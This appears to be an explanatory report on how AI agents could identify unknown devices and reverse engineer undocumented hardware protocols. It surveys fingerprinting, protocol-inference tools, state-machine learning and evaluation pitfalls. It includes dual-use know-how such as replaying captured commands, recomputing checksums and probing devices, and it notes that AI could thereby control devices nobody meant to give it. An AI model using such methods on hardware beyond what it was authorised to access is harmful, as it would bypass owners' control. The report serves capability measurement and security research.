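# Measuring AI capability to reverse engineer and control undocumented hardware interfaces

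## What is an undocumented hardware interface?

An undocumented hardware interface is a channel through which a device accepts commands or returns data under rules that its maker has not published. For example, a gadget may use a private message format to communicate with its phone app, or a chip may keep the test commands its designers used. Outsiders who want to use the channel have to reverse engineer it, which until recently required skilled people with plenty of time. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines reverse engineering as extracting knowledge from artefacts to deduce their design, function and operation.

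In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic predicted that AI models would soon be able to work with "previously unknown pieces of hardware". The prediction comes at the end of *Project Fetch* (2025), which describes a one-day experiment where Anthropic staff who were not roboticists programmed robot dogs. Half of the staff had help from Claude, the company's AI model. Connecting to the robot was surprisingly hard, and Claude helped most with that step. Anthropic reasoned that when models can help people do a task, they can often do it alone soon afterward.

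If the prediction holds, one limit on what AI can do in the physical world will weaken. A model that can work out how to control an unfamiliar device, without a manual or an engineer to connect it, is not limited to devices that someone has prepared. It can use many more, including some that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic also warned that skill with hardware might improve abruptly when AI systems speed up AI research. The same ability has many ordinary, legitimate uses. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) count writing drivers for undocumented parts and finding substitutes for discontinued ones as routine engineering.

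### From the app to the light

An invented example is a desk lamp that its owner controls from a phone. It contains a small processor, a radio, a row of LEDs, a circuit that sets their current, and a light sensor. The owner drags a slider to forty percent.

The app turns the slider's position into a message that follows a protocol, a set of rules for the format, order and meaning of messages. For instance, the lamp might ignore a brightness command until the phone has opened a session. The message may travel straight to the lamp by radio or go through a hub or the maker's server. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, treats the device, any special gateway, the companion app and the remote service behind it as components of one product. Its example includes a light bulb that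 needs a gateway to convert its data into network packets.

The message reaches the lamp's firmware, the stored software that runs the hardware. *Stop Starving or Stuffing Me* (2026) describes the firmware of small devices as a program dedicated to one task that loops endlessly, taking input, processing it and responding. The lamp's firmware checks the message, recognises a brightness command and computes the setting for the LED circuit.

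It then writes that setting into a register. The processor accesses a register as if it were a location in memory, but the register belongs to a piece of hardware, and writing to it makes the hardware do something. *Reactive Peripheral Modeling for Faithful Firmware Rehosting* (Wang, Hofhammer et al., 2026) sorts registers into control registers, which configure or trigger the hardware; status registers, which show its condition; and data registers, which carry input and output. In the lamp, a control register sets the LED current, a status register shows whether the radio has received anything, and a data register holds the sensor's latest reading. Hardware can also send the processor an interrupt to signal that an event has occurred, or use direct memory access to move data to or from memory while the processor does other work.

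Engineers call these hardware parts peripherals. *FlexEmu* (2025) points out that the peripherals on the chip itself are its only channels to the outside world, and they often connect to other parts such as sensors. Peripherals also hold internal state and trigger one another. Wang and colleagues describe a timer that starts a radio directly, with no firmware instruction in between. Suppose the lamp's LED circuit reduces the current when it overheats. The same command would then produce less light, though the app, the protocol and the firmware might contain no trace of this behavior.

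An interface can lie at any of these levels. *IoT Device Cybersecurity Capability Core Baseline* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2020) defines an interface as a boundary where a device and outside parties interact, and separates network interfaces from local ones, which require physical access. The lamp's radio link is a network interface, and a service socket under its base would be a local one. This definition leaves out the boundaries between parts inside the device, which makers also leave undocumented.

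The ESP32, a chip that provides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, is a well-known example. In March 2025 the security firm Tarlogic announced that it had found 29 undocumented commands in the chip, which is present in millions of mass-market devices, according to *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The commands belong to the interface between the upper layer of Bluetooth software, which handles matters such as pairing, and the lower layer, which runs the radio. Undocumented interfaces also exist at the lower level of hardware registers. Kaspersky (2023), a security company, reported that attackers had used a hardware feature in Apple's phone chips that, as far as it knew, no public document described. The feature responded to register addresses missing from the lists that tell software which parts a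 chip contains. Apple has since addressed the flaw. Zhou and colleagues write that shipping a peripheral without a register manual "drops its programming model", meaning the account of what each register does and in what order to use them.

### Degrees of documentation

Hardware interfaces can be undocumented to different degrees. The best-documented devices have a complete public manual. The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic released as a research preview in August 2026, goes further by specifying documentation for AI systems. Each device gets a driver, which is translating software that offers simple read and write commands. The driver also produces a reference file describing what the device can measure, what a user can adjust and which safety limits apply. Much of this information was previously in paper manuals, on somebody's computer or in people's heads, so even devices with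 manuals were often less documented than they seemed. The standard does not cover hardware that lacks a programming interface.

The next group of devices has scattered notes of uneven quality, such as forum posts, hobbyists' code or a data sheet for a similar model. The robot dog in Anthropic's experiment belonged to this group. Wrong notes can be worse than none. The team working without Claude believed an incorrect online claim and abandoned the easiest way of connecting to the dog.

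When a proprietary protocol has a working official app, outsiders have no specification to read, but they can use the app to produce correct messages on demand and learn what those messages do from the device's reaction. For the lamp, an investigator could move the slider and see how the traffic changes.

The hardest case is a device with neither notes nor an app, which leaves no correct example to imitate and only the device itself to study. Zhou and colleagues built a test close to this case. An agent receives the physical layout of a chip component that moves data, along with facts about how it connects to the rest of the system, and must write a driver that works in 30 hidden simulated scenarios. Technical faults and safety filters invalidated eleven of the thirteen runs, and one of the two valid runs passed. The task can therefore be done, but two runs are too few to estimate a success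 rate. The agent also had a full chip layout, which is far more information than the owner of a sealed lamp would have.

This ranking omits whether the device's software is available, which can matter more than notes. Tarlogic's *ESP32 hidden HCI vendor commands, technical details and use cases* explains that the firm found the 29 commands by reverse engineering chip software published by the maker, Espressif. No manual listed the commands, but anyone with the skill could have recovered them. An interface's undocumented status can also change. In its reply, *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands* (Jain, 2025), Espressif promised to document its vendor-specific commands and to release a patch removing access to the debug ones.

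### Unknown to whom?

Whether a device is documented is a separate question from whether it is new to a particular AI model. Suppose the lamp's maker published nothing, but its owners spent ten years comparing notes online. A model trained on those notes already has much of the information it needs. A lamp released last week with an excellent manual would be new to the model, but the model would only need to read the manual.

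Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that a reverse-engineering test is valid only if its targets are "unknown to the model". They note that many other security tests are compromised mainly by exact, detailed leaks of their material, but in reverse engineering even rough familiarity helps, because knowing what sort of program it is makes everything inside it easier to interpret. They therefore had experts write 19 private programs from scratch. The whole test, including these programs, took more than 5,000 hours to build. Modifying open-source programs would have taken much less work, but a model might still have recognised the overall design.

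Complete novelty is even rarer in hardware. A new lamp with a private protocol probably uses a common chip and a standard radio, and a model's training data will include plenty about both. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and it is lower still if the model can search the web.

Anthropic's phrase "previously unknown" leaves unclear who lacked the knowledge. Its robot dog was an off-the-shelf product about which a good deal had been written, so the experiment is decent evidence about hardware that is badly explained and unfamiliar to its users. It is much weaker evidence about a device on which no notes exist. The findings may extend to such a device, but this experiment can't establish that.

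### Agents and their tools

A language model on its own produces text. To affect a lamp, it has to work as an agent, using tools in a loop to pursue a goal. *Reveree* (2026) describes such an agent as alternating between reasoning and tool use. Hu and colleagues write that agents doing reverse engineering may break a task into parts, run analysis tools, inspect the output and revise their hypotheses.

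For the lamp, the tools might be a command line, a radio adapter, a program that turns firmware back into readable code, and a camera. If the agent suspects that a certain message changes the brightness, the camera lets it check. Anything that provides such an answer, to an investigator or to a grader, is an oracle. Without one, the agent can make plausible guesses but can't learn which are wrong.

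Anthropic saw this loop while testing its hardware standard. Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and adjusted again. It then wrote what it had learned into a script that aligned the laser in one run. This is useful because a model reasons too slowly for some equipment, while a script can run at the speed the equipment needs.

### Five levels of achievement

"The agent hacked the lamp" could mean anything from reading the lamp's model name to running it for a month. These possibilities fall into five levels.

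| Level | What the agent achieves | With the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Establishes the device's type, model or software version | Names the model and firmware version |
| Read | Gets data out of the device and interprets it correctly | Reports the light sensor's reading in the right units |
| Command | Makes the device carry out one chosen action | Switches the light on |
| Control | Produces a chosen result reliably, correcting errors on the way | Keeps the desk at a set brightness all evening |
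| Adapt | Keeps control when conditions change | Still keeps that brightness after a firmware update alters the commands |

The order reflects what the agent can accomplish, which does not always match difficulty. Some devices broadcast their model to anyone nearby, while others reveal nothing. An agent might reach Command without Identify by repeating a message that once switched the lamp on, without knowing what the message contains. The lamp would be obeying one command, but this would be a poor basis for Control because the agent could not work out the message for any other brightness.

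The gap between Command and Control is wide. In *Project Fetch*, Anthropic's follow-up to the robot dog experiment, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found that a newer Claude model connected to the robot and drove it within minutes, but could not steer a beach ball back to its starting point. The line between Control and Adapt is less clear. Good control of a lamp compensates for ordinary disturbances, such as clouds passing the window. Adapt begins when the old method stops working and the agent has to notice and find another.

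### Three obstacles

An agent may fail to use a device because it does not know which messages the device accepts or what the replies mean. Documentation provides this information. When there is no documentation, the agent has to work it out by reverse engineering the interface.

An agent may instead lack authority, meaning the keys, signatures or permissions the device requires. The 2020 NIST baseline recommends that devices restrict their interfaces to authorised parties, allow unneeded interfaces to be switched off, and verify software updates before installing them. It adds that permission to use a device in one way may not include permission to use it in another. For example, the lamp's owner can set the brightness, but only the maker can sign new firmware. An agent that understood every message in the protocol still could not install its own firmware without that signature.

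The ESP32 shows that people can know an interface exists without being able to use it. Tarlogic made the existence of the chip's 29 commands public, but Jain explains that nobody can trigger them over Bluetooth or the internet unless the product has some other flaw. Usually, only code already running on the chip with full privileges can reach them. Less often, the chip receives commands from a separate computer over a serial line, and an intruder would first have to take over that computer or get physical access to the line. Jain works for Espressif, the chip's maker, which had good reason to reassure its customers, but the argument depends on where the interface is, which outsiders can check. The commands did receive an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Espressif later shipped a fix.

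Whether a device is locked affects what a test of AI ability measures. A test on a lamp that its owner has already unlocked shows what the agent can work out, while a failure on a locked lamp may only show that the lock is good. Which test is more informative about danger depends on what access a real attacker would have.

An agent can still control physical effects poorly when it has the full manual and every key. According to Ilie and colleagues, moving the beach ball meant quickly seeing that it had gone off course, relating the error to the last command, and adjusting the next one. People managed this by hand after some practice. Sometimes an agent first has trouble recognising what kind of problem it faces. When researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used Anthropic's hardware standard to automate a protein test, foam in the samples caused errors. Changing the software would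 not have removed the foam, and the researchers had to guide Claude to see that the fault was physical.

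## How can an unknown device be identified?

Few devices are entirely new, so identification usually comes first. If an agent works out that the desk lamp contains an ESP32, it can use the chip's manuals, free software and years of hobbyists' notes. The lamp's own commands are still unpublished, but the agent only has to work out what the lamp's maker added. Recognising a software library or a product family also helps, because makers reuse parts. *IoT Sentinel* (Miettinen, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) mentions reports of a single software flaw that affected a full range of products. Agent designs also put identification early. For example, *Multi-agent, Multi-protocol IoT Exploitation And Trace Generation* (Bhatt and Balaji Reddy, 2026) assigns network discovery and service fingerprinting to dedicated sub-agents.

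Identifying a device can mean recognising one particular unit or recognising its type. *IoT Device Identification with Machine Learning* (Kostas and Kostas, 2026) treats this distinction as a basic choice of method. The type matters more for working out commands, because two lamps of the same model and software version should respond to the same messages, whoever owns them.

### Watching the traffic

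Passive fingerprinting identifies a device from recorded network traffic. It sends nothing to the device, so the device cannot detect it. Encryption hides the contents of messages but usually leaves their size, timing and destination visible, so a lamp that sends its maker's server a short message every minute is easy to distinguish from a camera streaming video.

*IoT Sentinel* is an early system of this kind. Each maker has its own setup procedure, so the system records the packets (the small units in which networks carry data) that a device sends when it is first connected to the home network. It describes each packet by 23 features that do not depend on the content, such as the packet's size, the protocols it uses and the order in which the device contacts new destinations. The first 12 distinct packets give 276 numbers. Each known device type has its own classifier, which accepts or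 rejects the recording. If several accept it, the system compares the full sequence of packets with stored examples and picks the closest type.

Miettinen and colleagues set up 27 types of device 20 times each, and their system correctly identified 81.5% of the 540 recordings. It identified 17 types more than 95% of the time and the other ten only about half the time, though random guessing would have been right 4% of the time. The errors among those ten were between similar products from the same maker. The system misidentified one pair, a kettle and a coffee machine, more than half the time.

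A siren, a water sensor and a motion sensor from D-Link, all with identical hardware and firmware versions, were also confused with one another. This did not matter to Miettinen and colleagues, who wanted to isolate vulnerable devices, because the three probably shared any vulnerabilities. The confusion is serious for an agent trying to use the device, because it could not tell whether it was about to read a sensor or set off an alarm.

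Traffic also changes with place and time. Maali, Alrawi and McCann (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based IoT Device Identification Models for Security Applications*, rebuilt ten published methods and tested them on 90 devices in Britain and the United States. Performance fell by 7.5% to 74% when the same models of device were on a different network. It fell by 19% after one week and by as much as 86% after a year. Some published accuracy figures are probably also too high. Maali and colleagues excluded one earlier comparison because its code tested the classifier on the classifier's training data.

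### Sending queries

Active fingerprinting identifies a device by sending it standard queries and comparing its replies with those of known devices. This works because two devices can follow the same standard and still differ in the options they support or the wording of their error messages. Many devices are easier to identify because they show their model name on a settings page or broadcast it to the whole network.

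*All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019) used this approach on data from 83 million devices in 15.5 million homes. The data came from scans that customers of Avast, an antivirus company, ran on their home networks. Avast's scanner first applied about 1,000 handwritten rules that look for telltale text in the devices' replies. On a test sample of 1,000 devices labelled by experts, the rules alone covered 60%. With machine-learning classifiers added, the scanner covered 92% and reached 96% accuracy. Its macro F1 score, which gives every device type equal weight, was only 0.80, suggesting that it did worse on uncommon types.

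The labels were broad, giving only a category such as "printer" and a manufacturer. The scanner took the manufacturer from the device's MAC address, a hardware address that begins with a prefix assigned to a company by a public registry. Sometimes that company made only the network part. For example, some PlayStation consoles have addresses that belong to the component makers FoxConn or AzureWave instead of Sony. This is a mistake in an inventory of household gadgets, but an agent might learn more from the component maker's name than from the brand, since it points to a part that may have its own documentation.

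Active fingerprinting fails when a firewall blocks the queries, the device does not reply, or the replies are false. *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (Kohno, Broido and Claffy, 2005) reports that two standard scanning tools could not tell 200 computers imitated by a program from real ones.

### Measuring the hardware

Physical fingerprinting relies on small manufacturing imperfections, which are much harder to imitate. Kohno and colleagues used the fact that every computer's clock runs slightly fast or slow. Many packets carry a timestamp from the sender's clock, so an observer can compare it with an accurate clock. Say that x seconds have passed for the observer since the first packet, while the device's timestamps have advanced by w seconds. The offset is

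y = w − x

and the slope of y plotted against x is the clock skew. A clock that gains 50 microseconds every second has a skew of 50 parts per million. Network delays make packets arrive late, which lowers y, so the method fits a line along the top edge of the points, where the least delayed packets lie.

The researchers measured 69 apparently identical PCs in a university computer room for 38 days. Their clock skews ranged from about −6 to 49 parts per million, while the highest and lowest daily estimates for any one machine differed by only 0.7 parts per million on average. Some machines were therefore easy to tell apart, but others had skews too similar to separate. From a recording of internet backbone traffic, the researchers estimated that skew provides at least six bits of information, enough to sort devices into 64 equally likely groups. Skew also exposed the 200 imitation computers,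 because one real machine was producing them all and their skews were nearly the same.

Kohno and colleagues came closest to reporting an accuracy figure for identification in an experiment with two recordings of the same internet link, made eight days apart. They hid the addresses in one recording and tried to match computers across the two. When they matched mainly by how long each computer had been running, 58% of the pairs were correct. Adding clock skew raised this to 88% but produced fewer pairs. A later paper, *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification*, found that the distribution of skews in a real network makes precise identification hard or even impossible.

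Radio transmitters have imperfections too, and these can be used to match a recorded signal to a known transmitter. The method needs a suitable receiver within range and earlier recordings of the same unit, so it can't identify a device that nobody has measured.

For an agent facing an undocumented interface, knowing which commands a device accepts is more useful than knowing which individual unit it is. Physical fingerprinting, even when it works perfectly, identifies only the unit. Clock skew, for example, can distinguish two PCs of the same model but can't be used to determine which commands that model accepts.

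### Labels from language models

Clues about a device's type are often short pieces of text, such as the name of a server it contacts. A conventional classifier needs examples of each piece of text, but a language model may already have learned what it refers to. In *What's on My Network?* (Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues, 2025), a model inferred from the product name "Speedport TV" that a device came from Deutsche Telekom, although the label it had to match named only the contract manufacturer.

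Mahmood and colleagues worked with 216,000 device profiles that volunteers had collected from their homes. They used a large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label each profile with a vendor, then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on those labels. The smaller model's accuracy depended heavily on the test.

| Test of the small model | Correct vendor |
|---|---|
| Held-out profiles, exact match with the label | 70.4% |
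| Held-out profiles, accepting plausible equivalents | 98.7% |
| 245 devices labelled by experts | 93.2% |
| Devices from a separate laboratory collection | 93.0% |
| 132 devices whose vendors were absent from the training profiles | 89.4% |

Exact matching is too harsh a measure, since it counts "Google" as wrong when the label is "Nest", a Google brand. The 98.7% figure is too generous, because it gives credit for plausible answers and because most of the labels came from another model. The experts' labels are a better guide, although the researchers drew those 245 devices from a subset with unusually informative traffic. Fingerbank, a commercial lookup service, identified only 29% of the same devices, so the improvement is large even if its exact size is uncertain.

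The result for absent vendors also calls for caution. None of the profiles used to train the small model came from those vendors, but Llama's original training data could have included information about them. The same kind of prior exposure makes tests of reverse engineering unreliable.

The model also relied heavily on the company name from the MAC address. Without it, accuracy on the experts' devices dropped from 93% to 68%. When informative clues were missing, the model sometimes made up a connection, and in one case it attributed a Lenovo device to Intel based on an acquisition that never happened.

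An agent could search the web for clues, but this does not always help. When Mahmood and colleagues added web search results to the prompts of GPT-4o reasoning step by step, its agreement with the experts fell from 0.82 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The search results were full of marketing text. BLMProbe, a 2025 system by Tian and colleagues, uses one agent to search the web for labels and another to check that they are consistent. It reached 95.86% accuracy across several protocols, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). Current models would probably handle messy search results better than the 2024 models in Mahmood's study, but they would still struggle where the traffic contains no clues.

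### Devices the classifier has never seen

Many of these accuracy figures come from closed-set tests, in which every test device belongs to a type the classifier was trained on. A closed-set classifier must assign even a new type of device to one of those types, so it picks the nearest match, as *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) explains for unauthorised radio transmitters. Open-set recognition adds an "unknown" label, typically used when the best match falls below a confidence threshold. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead models the boundaries of each known class, so that its neural network can assign a signal from outside those boundaries to an unknown class.

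Accuracy can hide the problem. In an invented example, a classifier is trained to recognize lamps, plugs and cameras. Its owner tests it on 100 recordings of each and ten of a door lock, which was not in the training data.

| Actual device | Labelled lamp | Labelled plug | Labelled camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Plug | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Camera | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Door lock (new) | 1 | 9 | 0 |

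The classifier labels 290 of the 300 known devices correctly, or 96.7%. Including the ten locks lowers its accuracy only to 93.5% (290 of 310), even though it mislabels every lock and calls nine of them plugs.

Now suppose the owner adds a confidence threshold. The classifier answers "unknown" for eight of the ten locks, but also for 15 known devices that it used to label correctly. Its accuracy falls to 91.3% (283 of 310), although anyone worried about new devices would prefer the version with the threshold. Known devices dominate the total because there are more of them.

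*From Flows to Functions* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on real devices. Its system identifies a device from the network services it uses over eight days, such as web connections or time requests. In a closed-set test on 13 device types, precision (the share of a label's uses that are correct) was 0.98, and recall (the share of a type's recordings that get the right label) was 0.97. When 22 unfamiliar types were added and the system could answer "unknown", precision fell to 0.79 and recall to 0.86.

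The system rejected ten of the 22 new device types almost every time and three others over half the time, but it could not reliably reject the remaining nine. It labeled about 80% of the recordings it wrongly accepted as one of two devices, a camera or a smart speaker. The overall score therefore greatly overstates how reliable the system was when it reported that camera.

*IoT Sentinel* can also reject a device as unknown when none of its classifiers matches the recording. However, its 81.5% figure comes from a test on only the 27 known types, so it doesn't show how well the system detects new ones. A language model can write any name instead of choosing from a list, but the name can be plausible and wrong. When Mahmood and colleagues set aside the least certain 15% of answers, accuracy on the rest improved by less than half a percentage point.

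### What a label leaves open

An agent that correctly identifies a device or its components knows where to look for information. It can use a chip's name to find the register manual, a library's name to find the supported message formats, and the product family to find owners' notes about an older model. The software version can help it check whether those notes still apply. For the lamp, this could reduce months of work to a search for a handful of commands.

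Those commands remain unknown if the lamp's maker invented them. Many unrelated products use Espressif chips, so the chip's manual can't show which pins the maker connected to the LEDs or which message makes them brighter. In another product, the same pin might switch a heater. A vendor's name narrows down the possibilities even less. Mahmood and colleagues point out that their system can't distinguish a camera from a thermostat made by the same company.

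Nor does a label supply any key the device demands.

A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one, because the agent may follow the wrong manual and misread every reply. It is safer for the agent to treat the label as a hypothesis and check whether the device's replies have the format that family uses. If they don't, the agent has reason to reconsider the label before sending any command that moves, heats or unlocks something.

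## How is an unknown protocol worked out?

Once an agent has identified the lamp's chip, it still has to work out the maker's own messages. Recovering a protocol by hand can take years. *Discoverer* (Cui, Kannan and Wang, 2007) reports that the volunteers behind Samba, a free program that shares files with Windows computers, spent 12 years on Microsoft's file-sharing protocol. Makers also keep changing their protocols. After Yahoo changed its messaging service, independent programmers sometimes needed a month to catch up, and some gave up.

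Protocol inference automates part of this work by recovering a protocol's rules from recorded messages, software that handles the messages, or a device's replies to test messages.

### The parts of a protocol

Suppose the lamp's app sends these eight invented bytes to set the brightness to forty percent.

| Byte | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 7 | 6 | 3 | 181 | 40 | 1 | 244 | 226 |
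| Meaning | Message type | Length of the rest | Session number | Session number | Brightness | Fade time | Fade time | Checksum |

An investigator who records the lamp's traffic doesn't see the bottom row and may not know that these eight bytes belong together. A long message can span several packets, so the investigator has to find where each message starts and ends. Messages also come in types, such as "open session" and "set brightness", and each type can have its own layout.

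The investigator then has to divide each message into fields. *Polyglot* (Caballero, Yin and colleagues, 2007) defines a field as the smallest continuous stretch of data with some meaning. In the lamp's message, bytes 6 and 7 form a single number (1 × 256 + 244 = 500), the fade time in milliseconds. Someone who reads them as two fields sees 1 and 244, neither of which makes sense alone.

An investigator who knows where each field starts and ends must still work out what it means. Byte 5 might be a brightness, a colour or a room number. Once the investigator knows that it is a brightness in percent, they can write messages that the app never sent.

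Finally, the lamp accepts some messages only in certain situations. For example, it accepts a brightness command only once a session is open. A state machine describes these rules by listing the possible situations, the messages the lamp accepts in each, and the situation each message leads to. *Protocol state machines and session languages*, by Poll, de Ruiter and Schubert, likewise distinguishes the language of individual messages from the sessions built from them.

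Replaying a recorded message requires almost none of this knowledge. If someone sends the eight bytes again a moment later, the lamp may well go to forty percent. The next day the session number will have changed, and the lamp will ignore the copy. Changing only byte 5 to 60 also fails, because the lamp verifies the checksum. The checksum is the remainder when the sum of the other bytes is divided by 256, so it would have to rise from 226 to 246. Some early tools replayed whole conversations by detecting and updating fields such as session identifiers and network addresses. Cui and colleagues note that these tools recovered only as much of the format as replay needed.

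### Scoring a guess

A tool might divide the lamp's message into seven fields, treating each of the first six bytes as a separate field and joining bytes 7 and 8. The true message has six fields, and the tool would have three of them right: the message type, the length and the brightness.

Precision is the share of the tool's fields that are correct, here 3/7 or 0.43. Recall is the share of the true fields that the tool found, here 3/6 or 0.50. The F1 score combines them in a way that stays low if either is low:

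F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.46

The same guess gets a much higher score if the researcher counts correct dividing lines instead of correct whole fields. The tool drew six lines, and the true message has five. Four coincide, which gives a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SEMPRE*, criticise an earlier tool, BinPRE, for this kind of scoring. In their example, an answer with only one of four fields right gets a precision of 0.6. They score whole fields, so their figures are not comparable with many older ones. Hu and colleagues report that results are also hard to compare across reverse-engineering research with language models, because studies differ in data, tools and evaluation.

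F1 also weights every field equally. An agent can dim the lamp without identifying the fade time, but it needs to identify the checksum.

### Recorded traffic

Cui and colleagues built Discoverer, a tool that works from recorded traffic alone. It breaks each message into pieces of text and single binary bytes, then groups messages that have the same pattern of pieces. Within each group, it compares the messages position by position. A value that never changes is probably a constant. If the values at one position differ between messages by exactly as much as the message sizes do, that position probably holds a length. The tool also looks for a value that determines the layout of everything after it, as the lamp's message type does, and splits the group by that value. It repeats these steps until no group splits further, then merges groups that have the same format.

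Cui and colleagues tested Discoverer on about ten million messages from a company network, in three protocols whose formats were already known. More than 90% of the formats it inferred corresponded to exactly one true format, although it typically produced about five versions of each. Its formats covered over 95% of the messages in every protocol, but only 32% to 43% of the true formats, because a few formats account for most traffic and the tool needs at least 20 similar messages to infer a format. Similarly, a recording of the lamp would contain many brightness commands, while the command that erases its settings might appear once or never. The test also left out part of the problem, since for two of the three protocols the researchers found the message boundaries with Ethereal, a program already built to parse those protocols.

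Binary fields are particularly hard to separate. Cui and colleagues give the example of a two-byte identification number that a computer assigns by counting upward. The high byte changes so rarely that it looks like a separate field. Discoverer therefore leaves most binary bytes separate, which avoids joining bytes that don't belong together but also means it recovers few true binary fields.

The method assumes that message contents are readable. Encryption hides the constants, lengths and repeated values that the method relies on, and the size and timing of the traffic are not enough to work out how to write a command.

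Even when the traffic is readable, a description can match every recorded message and still be wrong about messages that were not recorded. If the lamp's owner has only ever used brightness settings from 10 to 100, one investigator might conclude that byte 5 is a percentage, and another that it is a percentage up to 100 and that higher values start a colour program. Both descriptions fit the recording, so further analysis of it cannot decide between them. A new recording from the same app will not help either, because the app never sends the higher values. To find out, someone has to send such a value or look at the software that handles it.

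### Watching a program

Software that handles a message has to treat its fields correctly, so its behaviour reveals where they are. Caballero and colleagues used this idea in Polyglot, which takes a program and a message sent to it, labels every byte of the message, and follows the labels through each instruction, a technique called taint analysis. If the program combines two bytes into one number, they probably form a single field. If it uses a value to work out how far to jump ahead in the message, that value is probably a length. If it compares one byte after another with the same constant, that constant is probably a separator, such as the space between two words.

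A single message can therefore be enough, whereas Discoverer needs at least 20. Caballero and colleagues tried Polyglot on 11 programs that used five protocols, and compared its results with the formats in Wireshark (formerly Ethereal). Most field boundaries matched. Some differences arose because a program handled only part of the protocol. For example, one chat program skipped a field it didn't need, so Polyglot merged that field with its neighbour. Three internet name servers also treated different fields of the same query as unused. The method recovers one program's use of the protocol, which may be narrower than the protocol itself.

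Polyglot could not separate flags smaller than a byte or recognise checksums, timestamps and addresses. It also handled messages one at a time and did not infer a state machine. *Prospex* (Milani Comparetti, Wondracek and colleagues, 2009) does infer one, by watching a server during several complete sessions. It groups messages into types by their format, by the code the server runs in response, and by effects such as replies and changes to files. It then builds a tree of all the recorded sessions and merges branches that seem to lead to the same state.

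The merging is difficult because recorded sessions are nearly always valid. The computer scientist E. M. Gold proved that valid examples alone are not enough to learn even a regular language, meaning a set of sequences that a finite state machine can recognise. This is because the simplest machine that accepts every recorded session accepts everything, and no recorded session contradicts it. Prospex deals with this by using a rule of thumb that if one type of message came before another in every session, such as a login before a command, that order is required.

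This worked well for email. After learning from 16 sessions, Prospex could parse 29,832 of 31,903 real sessions that a different mail server had received. The remaining 6.5% were all encrypted. Its model of Microsoft's file-sharing protocol was weaker. It wrongly limited a client to one open file at a time, because the client in the 31 training sessions always happened to close one file before opening another.

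Milani Comparetti and colleagues also compared their state machines with reference versions built by hand. Every sequence that the inferred machines generated was valid, so precision was 1 for all four protocols. Recall was also 1 for three of them, but the inferred machine for file sharing accepted only 58% of the sequences that the reference machine generated. The reference machines left out functions that the training sessions had not used, so recall for the full protocol would be lower.

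Encryption is less of an obstacle here than with recorded traffic, because a program has to decrypt a message before acting on it. Prospex did not use this, but its developers pointed out that an analysis could start from the decrypted copy in the program's memory. However, the investigator needs the program and has to be able to run it under observation. Software that deliberately shuffles or disguises how it handles data can also defeat the analysis.

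### Querying the device

An investigator with neither a useful recording nor a program can still send messages to the device and observe its replies. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed how to learn a state machine this way. Its algorithm, L\*, sends an oracle two kinds of query, which are described in the University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. A membership query tests whether a particular sequence is valid. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed state machine is correct, and if it isn't, the oracle supplies a counterexample, a sequence that the machine gets wrong.

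Take a simplified lamp that knows three messages, *open*, *dim* and *close*, and replies "ok" or "refused". The learner proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It sends *dim* to a freshly started lamp, and the lamp refuses.
2. It restarts the lamp and sends *open*, then *dim*. This time the lamp replies "ok", so the situation after *open* must differ from the starting situation.
3. It sends *open*, *close* and then each of the three messages in turn, restarting between attempts. The lamp replies just as it did at the start, so the learner treats these as the same situation.
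4. When every further message leads to a situation that the learner has already seen, it proposes a machine, here one with two states.
5. If a counterexample turns up, the learner uses it to find the distinction it missed, adds states and continues.

For any regular language, this procedure finds exactly the right machine. The work grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

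The guarantee depends on equivalence queries, which a real lamp can't answer because it replies to messages but can't confirm that a model of it is complete. In practice, researchers run a large number of test sequences instead, and these can miss a hidden state. Suppose the lamp locks itself after five refused *dim* commands in a row. The two-state machine is then wrong, but tests with fewer refusals won't reveal the error. Testing every sequence soon becomes impractical. With ten types of message there are a million sequences of length six, which would take more than eleven days to test at one second each. Good algorithms choose their tests much more cleverly, but they can't rule out a state that can only be reached by longer sequences than those tested.

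L\* also assumes that the same sequence always gets the same reply and that the learner can return the device to its starting state. Later algorithms don't need the restart, but none of them can undo a permanent lockout. The first assumption can fail when replies depend on time or temperature. For example, a lamp that dims itself when hot will seem to reply inconsistently to the same sequence.

Despite these difficulties, the approach works on real products. Aarts, de Ruiter and Poll, in *Formal models of bank cards for free* (2013), extracted state machines from bank cards that they treated as sealed boxes, and reported that the method was fast and took little effort. Chalupar, Peherstorfer and colleagues, in *Automated Reverse Engineering using Lego®* (2014), applied it to the hand-held card readers that bank customers use at home, using a Lego robot to operate them. According to Radboud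 University's *ABN AMRO e.dentifier2*, the resulting models exposed a security flaw that had previously been found by hand, and confirmed that an updated reader no longer had it. *Combining Model Learning and Model Checking to Analyze TCP Implementations* describes a similar study of TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, that found several places where Linux, Windows or FreeBSD departed from the published standard.

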